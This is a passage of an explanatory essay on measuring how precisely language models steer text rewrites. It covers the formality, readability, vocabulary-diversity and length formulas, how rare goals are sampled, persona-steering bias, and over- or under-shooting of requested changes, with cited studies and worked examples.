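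| Attribute | Measured by | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | A change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid grade | 2.8 | 12.9 | 1.0 school grade |
| Formality | Heylighen-Dewaele score | 40.4 | 69.1 | 2.9 points |
| Variety of vocabulary | MTLD | 44.8 | 128.5 | 8.4 points |
| Length | Word count | 78 | 1,509 | 143 words |

The 64 source texts are drawn from the full collection, with unusual texts given a higher chance of selection. Each text gets 32 goals, which makes 2,048 requests. To create a goal, a program chooses three of the four attributes at random, shifts each up or down by between 0.1 and 0.7 while staying inside the scale, and leaves the fourth unchanged. Because all the requests concern the same 64 texts, a few awkward texts could affect the results more than they would if every request used a different text.

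Two simple programs show roughly what a large steering error is. A program that picked a random level for each attribute would have a median error of 0.770, according to Chang and colleagues. They don't give the figure for a program that copies every source, but a rough calculation from the rules above gives about two thirds if the sources are evenly spread.

The model receives the request in words, without the numbers, as an instruction such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", with the attributes in random order. The instruction uses "slightly" for requested shifts below 0.2, "much" for shifts above 0.5, and no modifier for shifts in between.

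"Slightly" could mean 0.12 or 0.18, so the researchers sort both the goals and the outputs into bands before computing the scores, with cut points at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in each direction. In the worked example, the request for an extra 0.4 of difficulty becomes "make this harder to read". The output that moved by 0.3 is in the same band as the goal, so its undershoot no longer affects the scores, but its extra formality still does.

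Bands remove some of the ambiguity, but they can differ widely from what users mean, as the length axis shows. On this scale, "longer" without a modifier means 286 to 716 extra words, so a model asked to make a 100-word paragraph longer should return 386 to 816 words. If it doubles the paragraph to 200 words, which many users would consider generous, the change falls in the "slightly" band and is scored as too small. For a 1,400-word article, however, 286 extra words is a modest addition.

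The rewrite in the earlier example, which went from 100 words to 400 when the user wanted a little more, moved 0.21 along this axis. That is barely outside the "slightly" band, and a 380-word rewrite would be inside it. People probably think about length in proportions, at least for short texts, so the current scale is a questionable basis for saying that a model makes them too long or too short. If the scale used the logarithm of the word count before rescaling, each step of 0.1 would correspond to a text about 34% longer, whatever its starting length.

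### Keeping the rewrite on topic

Since none of the four axes measures meaning, a model could hit a target with a text that has nothing to do with the source. To rule this out, Chang and colleagues strip away introductions such as "Sure, here is your rewritten text" and any visible reasoning, then ask Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, whether the source and the rewrite could describe the same event or story. One of the researchers reviews every pair that gets a no or an unreadable answer, plus 16 randomly chosen pairs that get a yes, and makes the final decision. The public code, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, also sends flagged texts to a person by default.

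The filter rejected at most six outputs in any probe, or about 0.3%, so it has almost no effect on the averages. The low rate suggests that this crude form of cheating is rare.

This check is much weaker evidence that the rewrites keep the facts straight. The judge model's instructions allow drastic differences in style and require only that the texts "very broadly discuss the same topics". A rewrite that changed who did what, or left out the point of the story, could easily pass. The sample is also small. Even if a researcher found all 16 accepted pairs in it to be fine, up to about 17% of all accepted pairs could be bad without making that result surprising.

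### What the formulas actually count

The accuracy of the three points depends on the functions that place them. Chang and colleagues chose formulas that a program can apply by fixed rules, so that the same text always gets the same score and anyone can check how it was calculated. If a language model did the scoring, a large steering error might come from the scorer rather than the model being tested. The drawback of the formulas is that all four count surface features of a text.

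The Flesch-Kincaid grade is meant to approximate the school grade, in the US system, at which someone could read a text:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

"Cats are animals" has three words and five syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 5.2. Replacing "cats" with "felines" adds one syllable and raises the grade to 9.2. Averaging over a longer text dampens such jumps, but the formula still uses only sentence length and word length. The Reddit posts often lack punctuation, so the researchers had to add missing full stops at the ends of paragraphs to keep the posts from scoring as harder than they are.

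In one of their examples, they asked a model to make a news story about a talent-show judge "much more informal", and it produced gossip in which the judge was "all like super angry at this guy". The reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which added 3.9 grades, while shorter words took away only 1.2. The formula counts this as a side effect in reading difficulty, though few people would find the gossip harder to read than the article. The example is also a good argument for simple formulas, since anyone can see exactly why the score went up and decide to disregard it.

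Readability formulas agree poorly with human readers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared the formulas with people's ratings of reading ease for 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation between those ratings and the Flesch-Kincaid grade was 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and immediately explained it as a very serious lung disease. Readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above.

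The formula was derived in 1975 for enlisted personnel in the US Navy, a purpose far from scoring summaries of research. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared a Flesch grade score with people's judgments of readability in five collections, which ranged from science lessons for children to excerpts from literature. The strength of the rank correlation, which reflects how often two measures put a pair of texts in the same order, ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. When people explained their judgments, they mentioned vocabulary most, but also examples, analogies, and whether a topic belonged in high school or at university, none of which the formula measures.

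However, both studies compare different texts, whereas the probe compares a text with its own rewrite. The topic stays roughly the same between the two versions, which removes one of the main reasons readers and formulas disagree. So the formula may work better for rewriting than these correlations suggest, though nobody seems to have checked by asking people.

The formality score has a similar weakness. Heylighen and Dewaele, who invented it, call it "coarse-grained" in *Formality of Language* (1999). The score adds the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles in a text, subtracts the percentages of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, then adds 100 and divides the total by two, giving a result between 0 and 100.

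The formula assumes that formal language avoids depending on context. "I'll see him tomorrow" makes sense only to someone who knows who is speaking, about whom, and on what day. Heylighen and Dewaele's formal version is "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999". Pronouns and many adverbs refer to the context, while nouns mostly don't. "They destroyed a building" scores 50, since half of its words count toward formality and half count against it, and "The destruction of a building" scores 100. Heylighen and Dewaele consider the passive "A building was destroyed" more formal than "They destroyed a building", but it also scores 50 if "was" counts as a verb.

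They call this kind of formality deep, and distinguish it from surface formality, which is attention to form for the sake of convention. They expect the two to go together most of the time, but a user who asks for a more formal email may well want the surface kind. "The guy nicked the car" and "The man stole the car" get the same score because they have the same word classes in the same order. A model that only cleaned up the slang in a text would therefore appear to have ignored the request.

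The score does sort whole genres well. In Dutch, Heylighen and Dewaele found averages of about 39 to 44 for speech, 52.5 for novels, 58.2 for family magazines and 68.1 for newspapers. If English is roughly similar, the probe's formality axis runs from conversation to newspaper prose, and a shift of 0.2, the largest that counts as "slightly", is about the difference between a novel and a family magazine. *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015) lists the score's reliance on context-dependent words alone as a limitation and notes that a sentence's formality differs from a document's. The probe uses texts of at least 50 words, which are closer to the documents the score was designed for.

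The probe measures variety of vocabulary with the measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD. A program reads through the text, tracking the ratio of different words to total words. When the ratio drops below 0.72, the program records how many words it took and starts counting again from the next word. In "the cat saw the dog and the", the seventh word brings the ratio down to five out of seven, or 0.71, so the first stretch is seven words long. The score is the average length of these stretches. Repetitive text scores low because its ratio falls below 0.72 sooner.

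MTLD exists because the plain ratio falls as texts get longer, which would make every long text look repetitive. But *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients, applies MTLD only to conversations with at least 100 words from the patient, because the score is unstable below that. Chang and colleagues set their minimum at 50 words, and some of the rewrites will be shorter than their sources because the user asked for that. Shortening an already short text could therefore change its diversity score even if its wording is just as varied as before.

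Even when MTLD is stable, it measures only part of what people perceive as varied language. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) describes seven dimensions. One is repetition, and others include how different the words are from each other and whether some of them stand out. Replacing "big" with "large" has the same effect on MTLD as replacing it with "gargantuan".

### Checking the formulas against a judge

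Chang and colleagues tested whether their formulas pick up changes that a reader would notice, using Llama 3.1 8B as the reader. They gave it pairs of a source and its rewrite and asked which was harder to read, more diverse in its language, more verbose and more formal. Its answers matched the formulas on the direction of the change in 84.1% of pairs for length, 73.3% for formality, 73.2% for reading difficulty and 67.0% for diversity, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

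These figures are hard to interpret because either side could be responsible for a disagreement. The judge's ratings conflicted with word counts in about one pair in six, even though word counts are exact. These may be mistakes, or the judge may have applied "verbose" to wordy texts rather than long ones. When Cachola and colleagues compared the same small model with human ratings of reading ease, the correlation was only 0.45, which is better than the formula's 0.16 but too low to treat the model's ratings as authoritative.

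The check also covers only the direction of a change, while steering error and miscalibration depend on its size. Agreement that a rewrite is more formal than its source doesn't show that a change of 0.3 on the formality axis is three times as noticeable as a change of 0.1. The check does make it unlikely that the formulas measure something unrelated to their names, but the evidence is weaker for diversity, where the judge and the formula disagree on a third of the pairs.

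### Replacing the formulas

In reply to complaints about particular formulas, Chang and colleagues say their choice is "illustrative, not normative", and the definitions of error, miscalibration and orthogonality stay the same whatever functions supply the coordinates. Anyone who prefers a different measure of formality can use it, as long as it has been validated. The mathematics does allow this, so a bad formula casts doubt on the results obtained with it but not on the framework. Replacing a formula takes some work, because MLD3 lists custom goals in the code as supported but undocumented.

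Better measures exist. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate formality from 0 to 1 and compared its ratings with human ones. For English, the correlation was 0.77, close to the 0.81 between two sets of human ratings of the same texts. There were only 30 English texts, so the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.56 to 0.88. For Russian, the measured correlation was just 0.37. For readability, all three judge prompts that Belem and colleagues tried did better overall than any traditional formula, with correlations of up to 0.73.

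A judge model that ranks texts well can still be poor at measuring how far apart they are. Belem and colleagues asked one for a readability score from 0 to 100, and on the science lessons 81.3% of its scores fell on just three values. Such a judge would miss many small changes and exaggerate others, which is a serious fault when the goal is to tell whether a text became slightly or much harder. This judge also gave lower scores to texts that contained numbers and names, while another's scores depended more on scientific terms and equations.

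For now, it seems sensible to run the probe with both kinds of measure. If a model shows the same side effect under both the formula and a validated judge, the finding does not depend on counting syllables.

### Weighing one attribute against another

Even with perfect measures, researchers would still have to decide how much each attribute should count. Steering error weights all four axes equally, so on the probe's scales, an error of one school grade in difficulty counts as much as an error of 2.9 points in formality or 143 words in length. These equivalences come from the collections the researchers happened to use and the 2,048-word limit they set to save money, not from anything about users. With a higher limit, the length axis would cover a wider range of word counts, so 300 superfluous words would add less to the error.

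The weights can change which of two outputs is better. The earlier output at (0.8, 0.7) was 0.1 too difficult and 0.3 too formal. Another output, at (0.45, 0.4), left formality unchanged but fell 0.25 short on difficulty. With equal weights, the second is closer to the goal, with an error of 0.25 against 0.316. For a user who cares half as much about formality, the first output's error shrinks to 0.18, making it the closer of the two. The new weights also lower its orthogonality score from 0.51 to 0.29, although the text is the same.

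Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows what users care about, and any other choice would need data on their preferences. A benchmark could publish the error on each axis next to the total, so that readers could apply their own weights.

Using straight-line distance also assumes that a writer can change each attribute freely. In theory that is possible for difficulty and formality, since the difficulty formula counts syllables and sentence lengths and the formality formula counts word classes. Chang and colleagues assume that every goal is feasible and keep each attribute's target within its scale, but some combinations may still be unachievable for some texts. For example, it may be very hard to turn an 80-word Reddit post into 1,000 words of highly formal prose at a third-grade reading level without inventing material, and no one has measured how close a skilled editor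 would get. When a combination is unachievable, the lowest possible steering error is above zero, so part of what the probe records as the model's failure is due to the request.

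## Coverage: are rare goals tested, and are they served worse?

Suppose 90% of the requests a model receives are for common goals and 10% are for rare ones, and the model succeeds at 95% of the common requests and 40% of the rare ones. If testers sample requests in the proportions in which they arrive, the model scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. If testers give the two groups equal weight, it scores 67.5%.

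Tests can neglect rare goals, and models can serve them worse, but either can happen without the other. If the model in the example also succeeded at 95% of rare requests, both tests would score it at 95%, so leaving out rare goals would not make the score wrong.

A test built from real traffic can also miss rare goals by chance. If a goal accounts for one request in 1,000, a benchmark of 500 randomly sampled requests has a 61% chance of missing it.

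### What people ask chatbots for

ChatGPT is probably the most widely used chatbot. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations into 24 categories, without any person reading them. Three broad topics made up about 77% of use: practical guidance such as tutoring and how-to advice (29%), writing (24%) and looking for information (24%). The same three topics still led a year later, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

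Finer categories show how long the tail of rare requests is. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) used Anthropic data that matched over four million prompts for its Claude models to 35,014 work tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts, and the top 500 for just under 80%. The other 34,500 or so made up about a fifth, so each came up on average about once in 170,000 prompts. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts that mirrored this traffic would include at most about 200 of these rarer tasks and miss more than 34,000.

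But benchmarks don't match traffic closely. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) used a language model to label 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks. The table compares the papers from the first eight months of 2026 with the ChatGPT figures.

| Subject | Share of ChatGPT messages, 2024–25 | Share of benchmark papers, January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.2% | 19.7% |
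| Mathematics | 3% | 9.2% |
| Tutoring and education | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Writing, or language and communication | 24% (mid-2025) | 11.3% |

The categories match only roughly. A paper can have several labels, and 39% of the papers cover general abilities, which may include writing. Counting papers also gives an unused benchmark the same weight as one that every developer reports.

The comparison depends even more on which service's traffic is counted. *State of AI* (2026) examined OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and measured use in tokens instead of messages. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% later in the year. Benchmarks therefore over-represent programming almost fivefold relative to ChatGPT's messages but under-represent it relative to OpenRouter's tokens. The ChatGPT figures probably understate technical use because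 OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding tool, Codex.

Benchmarks miss some common requests, even though Chang and colleagues suspect that they lean towards common ones. Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing someone's work, such as checking an email for tone, although this was the second most common of the six abilities they identified in the Claude data. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want practical knowledge and structured explanations.

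Public chat logs, which some developers use to build benchmarks, are also skewed. WildChat collects conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for using a third-party chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that practical guidance made up 14.7% of use in WildChat's Australian conversations, compared with 28.8% for ChatGPT worldwide. Some of that difference may be because Australians use chatbots differently, but people who choose an unusual interface and agree to publish their chats are unlikely to be typical users.

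None of these studies shows how often people want a text to become more formal rather than less. About two thirds of the writing requests in Chatterji and colleagues' data are for changes to text the user supplied, so roughly one message in six is a request of this kind. But the editing category doesn't separate requests to make an email more formal from requests to make it friendlier.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in their own *How People Use ChatGPT*, found the same problem with other topics. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and noted that "practical guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. When they used a program to group the conversations without fixed categories, they found local uses, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, so a goal that is rare worldwide can be common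 in one country.

Chang and colleagues say that users often ask for rewrites that are "more formal and longer" but rarely for ones that are "more formal but shorter". This is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than counts. They searched WildChat and another public log for keywords and found that people do ask for changes like those in the probe, such as a user who replied to a first draft with "write less formal".

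There is good evidence for the first claim in its general form, because benchmarks weight tasks very differently than users do, and small samples of traffic inevitably omit most rare tasks. It is still only a reasonable guess that existing tests neglect particular directions of rewriting.

### Spreading the test evenly

Chang and colleagues' candidate source texts are concentrated in some regions of goal-space and sparse in others. The researchers use a classifier, a program that learns to tell two groups apart, to decide how much more often to select the unusual texts.

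They start with the positions of the real texts in goal-space and add an equal number of artificial points, scattered at random. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, then estimates the probability that a point at position $z$ is a real text. Writing $C=1$ for "real" and $C=0$ for "artificial", the weight of a text at $z$ is

$$w(z) = \frac{P(z \mid C=0)}{P(z \mid C=1)} = \frac{1 - P(C=1 \mid z)}{P(C=1 \mid z)}$$

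The first fraction is the density of artificial points at $z$ divided by the density of real texts there. It equals the second fraction by Bayes' rule, because the two groups are the same size. A text's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.

Suppose that among formal, difficult texts, real texts are four times as dense as artificial points. Four out of five points there are real, so the probability is 0.8 and the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that among informal texts with difficult sentences, real texts are a quarter as dense as artificial points. The probability there is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each text in the sparse region is then 16 times as likely to enter the test as each text in the crowded one, which exactly offsets the 16-fold difference in density.

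The correction is only as good as the classifier's estimates. A plain logistic regression on the four coordinates can detect that real texts become more common towards one end of an axis, but not that they cluster in the middle and thin out at both ends. If the clustering were symmetrical around 0.5, the regression would estimate a probability of about 0.5 for every text and weight them all equally. Text attributes often cluster around a middle value, so the resulting sample may be more even than the original collection but still not close to uniform. Reweighting also can't add kinds of text that the collection lacks.

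Goals need no classifier, because a program generates them. They aren't spread perfectly evenly either, since each target has to stay inside the scale. For a text with a formality of 0.8, the program draws a shift between −0.7 and −0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.2. The upward range is a seventh of the total, so when formality is one of the attributes to change, only one request in seven is to make that text more formal.

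### Whether an even spread is the right one

A sample can be uniform only with respect to particular axes and scales. A uniform spread along the probe's length axis puts half the weight above 794 words, but a uniform spread along a logarithmic axis would put only 22% there. Neither scale is neutral, and the choice of axes matters too. If someone split reading difficulty into sentence length and word length, that one user concern would get twice as many requests.

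An even spread also gives weight to goals that hardly anyone has. Three quarters of the probe's requests involve variety of vocabulary, which people seem to ask about rarely. When Chang and colleagues searched the chat logs for words such as "diversity" and "variety", they found no relevant requests. Their examples of people asking for more or less varied wording all came from a search for "repetitive". The search wasn't exhaustive.

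Traffic doesn't give the correct weights either, because what people ask for depends partly on what the product does well. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests involving images and other media rose from 2% of messages to just over 7% within a year, jumping sharply in April 2025 after OpenAI released a better image generator. A traffic-weighted test from before the release would have given image requests little weight, partly because the old product was bad at them. Similarly, users who have learned that a model can't write both formally and briefly may have stopped asking it to.

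Oversampling rare goals also gives a more precise estimate of their success rate. In the example at the start of this section, a traffic-based test of 500 requests would contain about 50 rare ones, so the 95% margin of error on their 40% success rate would be about 14 percentage points. If half of the 500 requests were rare, the margin would be about 6 points.

This is a reason to sample evenly, but not necessarily to report an evenly weighted average. An average of 67.5% could come from a model that succeeds at 95% of common requests and 40% of rare ones, or from a model that succeeds at 67.5% of both. With separate scores for each group, readers can apply their own weights and don't have to agree on the right distribution of goals. For the first model, a company whose traffic is 90% common requests would calculate a success rate of 89.5%, and a specialist publisher whose requests are 80%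 rare would calculate 51%.

### The missing test of rare requests

If models served rare goals worse, scores should fall when a test gives those goals more weight. Chang and colleagues appear to test this by running the probe on source texts selected with and without the weights. The scores were similar, and slightly worse without the weights. From this, they infer that common goals may be slightly harder, if anything, and that an excess of common cases doesn't explain the failures.

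However, the comparison changed only the source texts, and the program drew goals by the same rules in both runs. Different source texts leave slightly different room for change, but the set-up did not make a request such as "more formal but shorter" rare in one run and frequent in the other. The null result therefore provides little evidence about unusual requests. It suggests that models rewrite unusual texts about as well as typical ones, or that the reweighting was too weak to matter.

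To test the second claim, the researchers would have had to vary the goals. They could have drawn one set of requests in the proportions found in real rewriting conversations and another evenly across goals, then run both sets on the same source texts.

### Requests that go against the usual pattern

Chang and colleagues also provide more relevant evidence by comparing two kinds of request. Difficult texts tend to be formal and easy texts informal. Correlated requests follow this pattern, such as a request for a text that is harder to read and more formal, while anti-correlated requests go against it, such as a request for one that is harder but less formal.

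Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in late 2024, had a median steering error of 0.404 on correlated requests and 0.535 on anti-correlated ones, about a third higher. If the two groups were of similar size, the researchers' test statistic implies that the anti-correlated request had the larger error in about 70% of pairs containing one request of each kind. GPT-4.1, a DeepSeek model and Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a mean orthogonality of 0.216 on correlated requests and 0.330 on anti-correlated ones.

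"Anti-correlated" describes how attributes go together in existing texts, not how often users ask for them, so this result doesn't prove that models fail on rare goals. A bank that wants its letters to be formal but easy to read is making an anti-correlated request, and so is a government office that has to explain a tax rule in plain language. Such requests may be quite common. A request for text that is harder to read but less formal is stranger, and it would be useful to score the two directions separately.

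Anti-correlated requests may also be harder for any writer, at least as the probe measures them. Nouns raise the formality score and pronouns lower it, and nouns usually have more syllables than the pronouns they replace, so making a text more formal tends to raise its reading grade as well. This helps a writer who is asked to raise both, but a writer asked to raise formality and lower the grade has to offset the increase, for example by shortening the sentences.

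A model that tends to change the two attributes together would produce the same gap even if both kinds of request were equally common and equally easy, because that tendency helps with correlated requests and hurts with the other kind. Training later closed most of the gap in orthogonality for Llama 3.1 8B, but mainly because its results on correlated requests got worse, so this doesn't show how much of the gap was unavoidable.

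### Personas with unusual combinations of traits

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) control for difficulty better in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They asked seven models to write statements from the point of view of a persona, which combines a demographic trait with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They took the opinions from surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. A persona is "incongruous" if survey respondents with the trait are less likely than others to hold the opinion.

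The researchers chose 20 opinions for each of three contrasts: liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, and women and men. They tested every opinion with each trait and with no trait, and collected 105,000 statements. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite. On a sample of 1,200 statements, its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters. The table gives the average share of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

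| Contrast | Opinion alone | Opinion with a matching trait | Opinion with a clashing trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Averaged over the three contrasts, models did 9.7 percentage points worse when the trait clashed with the opinion than when it matched. The opinions can't explain this gap, because the same ones appear in every column. A sentence in favour of a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants would count as a success whether the persona was liberal or conservative, so a model could have succeeded by ignoring the trait. Models did about as well with a matching trait as with no trait, so almost all of the gap comes from clashing traits making them do worse.

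Liu and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the demographic label and write what most people in the group would say, even when the prompt specifies the opposite view. The models' default opinions seem to matter less. A model was easier to steer towards the side of an issue it favoured in a multiple-choice survey only 51.5% of the time, which is about chance.

The instructions may explain part of the gap. Models were told to write statements that the persona would agree with and other people would disagree with. For a liberal who supports military spending, "other people" could mean other liberals or opponents of military spending, and a model might resolve the ambiguity by writing something typically liberal. When the persona's traits usually go together, both readings lead to much the same statement.

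The seven models are also old (versions of Llama 2 and Tulu 2, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo), and newer ones may behave differently. Even among these seven, the gap between matching and clashing traits varied a great deal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable, did about equally well with both on gender (98.0% and 98.6%), but on politics it fell from 100.0% with matching traits to 83.5% with clashing ones. The small Tulu 2 7B fell from 90.0% to 63.8%. Better instruction following seems to reduce the problem but not remove it where the association is strongest. GPT-3.5 Turbo's statements were also much more alike than the other models', so despite its high score it portrayed the people it was imitating narrowly.

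### Rarity or difficulty?

An incongruous persona, like an anti-correlated request, need not be rare. If 70% of liberals and 40% of conservatives held some opinion, a conservative who held it would count as incongruous despite agreeing with 40% of conservatives. Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. Having some unusual combination of views is therefore common, even though any particular combination may be unusual. A model that defaults to the typical views of a group will misrepresent many of its members.

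Both studies fit the idea that models do worse when a request contradicts an association in their training text. This is narrower than the claim that models serve rare goals worse. A request to rewrite a recipe for a lighthouse keeper is rare but contradicts nothing, and neither study gives a reason to expect failure there. A request for a plain-language legal letter does contradict an association, but such requests may be common. The inherent difficulty of the tasks could explain much of the gap in the rewriting study, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap in the persona study.

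To separate rarity from difficulty, researchers would need to know how often users make each kind of request and how hard each kind is, neither of which the probe measures. A company with chat logs could count requests by having a classifier record the direction of each requested change, much as Chatterji and colleagues recorded topics without reading anyone's messages. Researchers could measure difficulty by giving the same requests to skilled editors and scoring their rewrites with the same formulas. If models still did worse on rare requests than on common ones that editors handled equally well, rarity would be the likely cause.

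## Miscalibration: changing too much or too little

A rewrite is miscalibrated if it moves the text in the requested direction by the wrong amount. In machine learning, the word usually describes a model's confidence. For example, a model is miscalibrated in this sense if it gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and only 60 are right. The two properties are unrelated, so a model could estimate its own accuracy perfectly and still turn one paragraph into three pages when a user wants it slightly longer.

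### What "slightly more formal" asks for

Someone who asks for a slightly more formal letter specifies the direction of the change but not its exact size. Most people would expect a small but noticeable difference, and a bigger one for "much more formal", but neither phrase corresponds to a specific number. If a rewrite misses a numerical target, the cause may be the vague wording, the numbers the tester chose, or the model's poor control over how much it changes the text.

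Whether a rewrite counts as correct can depend heavily on the cutoffs the tester chooses. In the probe by Chang and colleagues, "slightly" covers a rise of up to 0.2 on the scale, so a rewrite that raises formality by 0.19 is correct, while one that raises it by 0.21 falls in the next band. Replacing one pronoun with a noun in a 175-word text is enough to make that difference.

The published scores fit a scheme in which each band counts as one step, so "slightly" is 1 step, no modifier is 2 and "much" is 3. With whole steps, miscalibration is always a fraction whose denominator is the sum of the squared steps in the request. The reported medians have this form: 0.444 is 4/9, which fits a request of 2, 2 and 1 steps, and 0.455 is 5/11, which fits 3, 1 and 1. Under this scheme, if the user wants only formality changed, the rewrite at 0.21 has moved two steps instead of one. Its miscalibration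 is 1, the same as if the model had left the text unchanged.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say moderate miscalibration may be acceptable, because a model may not share their idea of what "slightly" and "much" mean.

A tester can avoid cut points by checking only the order of the outputs. For example, "slightly" should produce less change than "extremely". *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) had a model turn ten intensity words into numbers, with no other context and with sampling at its least random setting. The ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 0.50 in all 30 runs, and "drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 0.70. These ties are understandable because people also use some of these words interchangeably, but it is hard to justify "moderately" giving 0.45, less than "slightly".

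The same weakness appears when models write text. *DIAL* (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B to work a given concept into its answers, with prompts that ended in a line ranging from "Follow this instruction very slightly" to "Follow this instruction extremely". Judge models rated how strongly the concept came through, from 0 to 2. Between the weakest and strongest wording, one judge's average rose from 1.15 to 1.36 and another's from 1.49 to 1.69. Numeric levels from 1 to 10 worked no better, with rises of 0.15 and 0.10, so vague adverbs can't be the main problem, although a person might also ignore the adverb in such an oddly worded instruction.

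Word counts remove the vagueness, since 200 words means the same to everyone, but models still miss them. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of length instructions, also asked models to end by stating how many words they had written. The stated counts were consistently closer to the requested length than the real counts were, and a model that can't tell how much it has written can hardly correct its length.

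### What the 2025 scores showed

In the main test by Chang and colleagues, which used four attributes, median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, reported 0.353 for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger and newer GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models generally did better too. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the numbers are out of date, but the trend suggests that miscalibration shrinks as models improve.

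The prompt mattered about as much as the size of the model. The standard prompt included a strict instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural. Without that instruction, and with concrete suggestions such as using fewer contractions, the 8B model's median fell from 0.667 to 0.444, about the same as the 70B model's median with the instruction. Part of the smaller model's apparent difficulty in judging how much to change therefore came from the prompt. The instruction may also have limited the changes the user did want.

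### Do models overshoot?

The first version of the paper described miscalibration as overshooting, while the published version also includes undershooting. The formula always covered both, but it drops the sign of the error, so the scores can't show which is more common.

The bands also give the probe more chances to record a shortfall than an overshoot. A model can't overshoot "much", because that band has no upper limit, and it can fall short of "slightly" only by not moving or by moving in the wrong direction. About a third of the requested shifts are "much" and a sixth are "slightly", before the ends of the scale rule out some of the larger shifts.

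One result from the paper suggests that the untrained Llama 3.1 8B probably changed texts too little in most cases, though this is an inference because nobody has published the signed errors. In the simpler test of reading difficulty and formality, where each request changed one of them, the model's mean miscalibration was 0.986, or 0.984 without the texts it copied, which score exactly 1. A score near 1 can result from changing too much or too little, but the rewrites were very close to their sources, scoring 0.864 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1. When training made the model edit more heavily, mean miscalibration fell to 0.294.

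Studies that record the direction of errors find both kinds. In *LIFEBench*, most models wrote too much when the requested length was short and too little when it was long.

Models can change the emotional intensity of their text much less than users request. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) measured how far the emotion in a model's text moves when the requested emotion moves by one unit. This ratio, called the gain, should be 1 but was far lower. Suppose a user requests levels of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, where negative numbers mean unpleasant emotions, and the model delivers −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The gain is only 0.2, but the correlation between request and result is perfect. An evaluation that reports correlations would therefore give this model a perfect score, even though hardly anyone would call its text emotional.

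The paper attributes the problem to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The candidate answers seldom contained strong emotion, so the training had few strongly emotional answers to make more likely.

A request for a persona can produce the opposite error, too much change. *DIAL* added a level to persona prompts, such as one for a humorous assistant, where 0 meant ignoring the persona, 1 following it normally and 2 following it as strongly as possible. At level 0.5, Gemma 2 9B averaged 91.0 out of 100 for persona strength over seven personas, compared with 92.6 with no level and 92.8 at level 2. In six models, the stated level never shifted the average by more than 6.6 points. A user who asks for a little humour therefore gets about as much as one who asks for a lot. Nobody has defined the right score for level 0.5,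 so the size of the exaggeration is unknown, but the persona should at least look weaker at that level than at full strength.

These findings fit a simple pattern, in which a model has a habitual size of change and adjusts it too little:

$$\text{actual change} = h + g\,(\text{requested change} - h)$$

Here $h$ is the habitual size and $g$ is the gain. If $h$ is 0.35 and $g$ is 0.3, a request for a change of 0.1 produces a change of 0.275, nearly three times the requested amount. A request for 0.7 produces 0.455, about two thirds of the requested amount. The same model overshoots small requests and undershoots large ones, so its average signed error could be zero.

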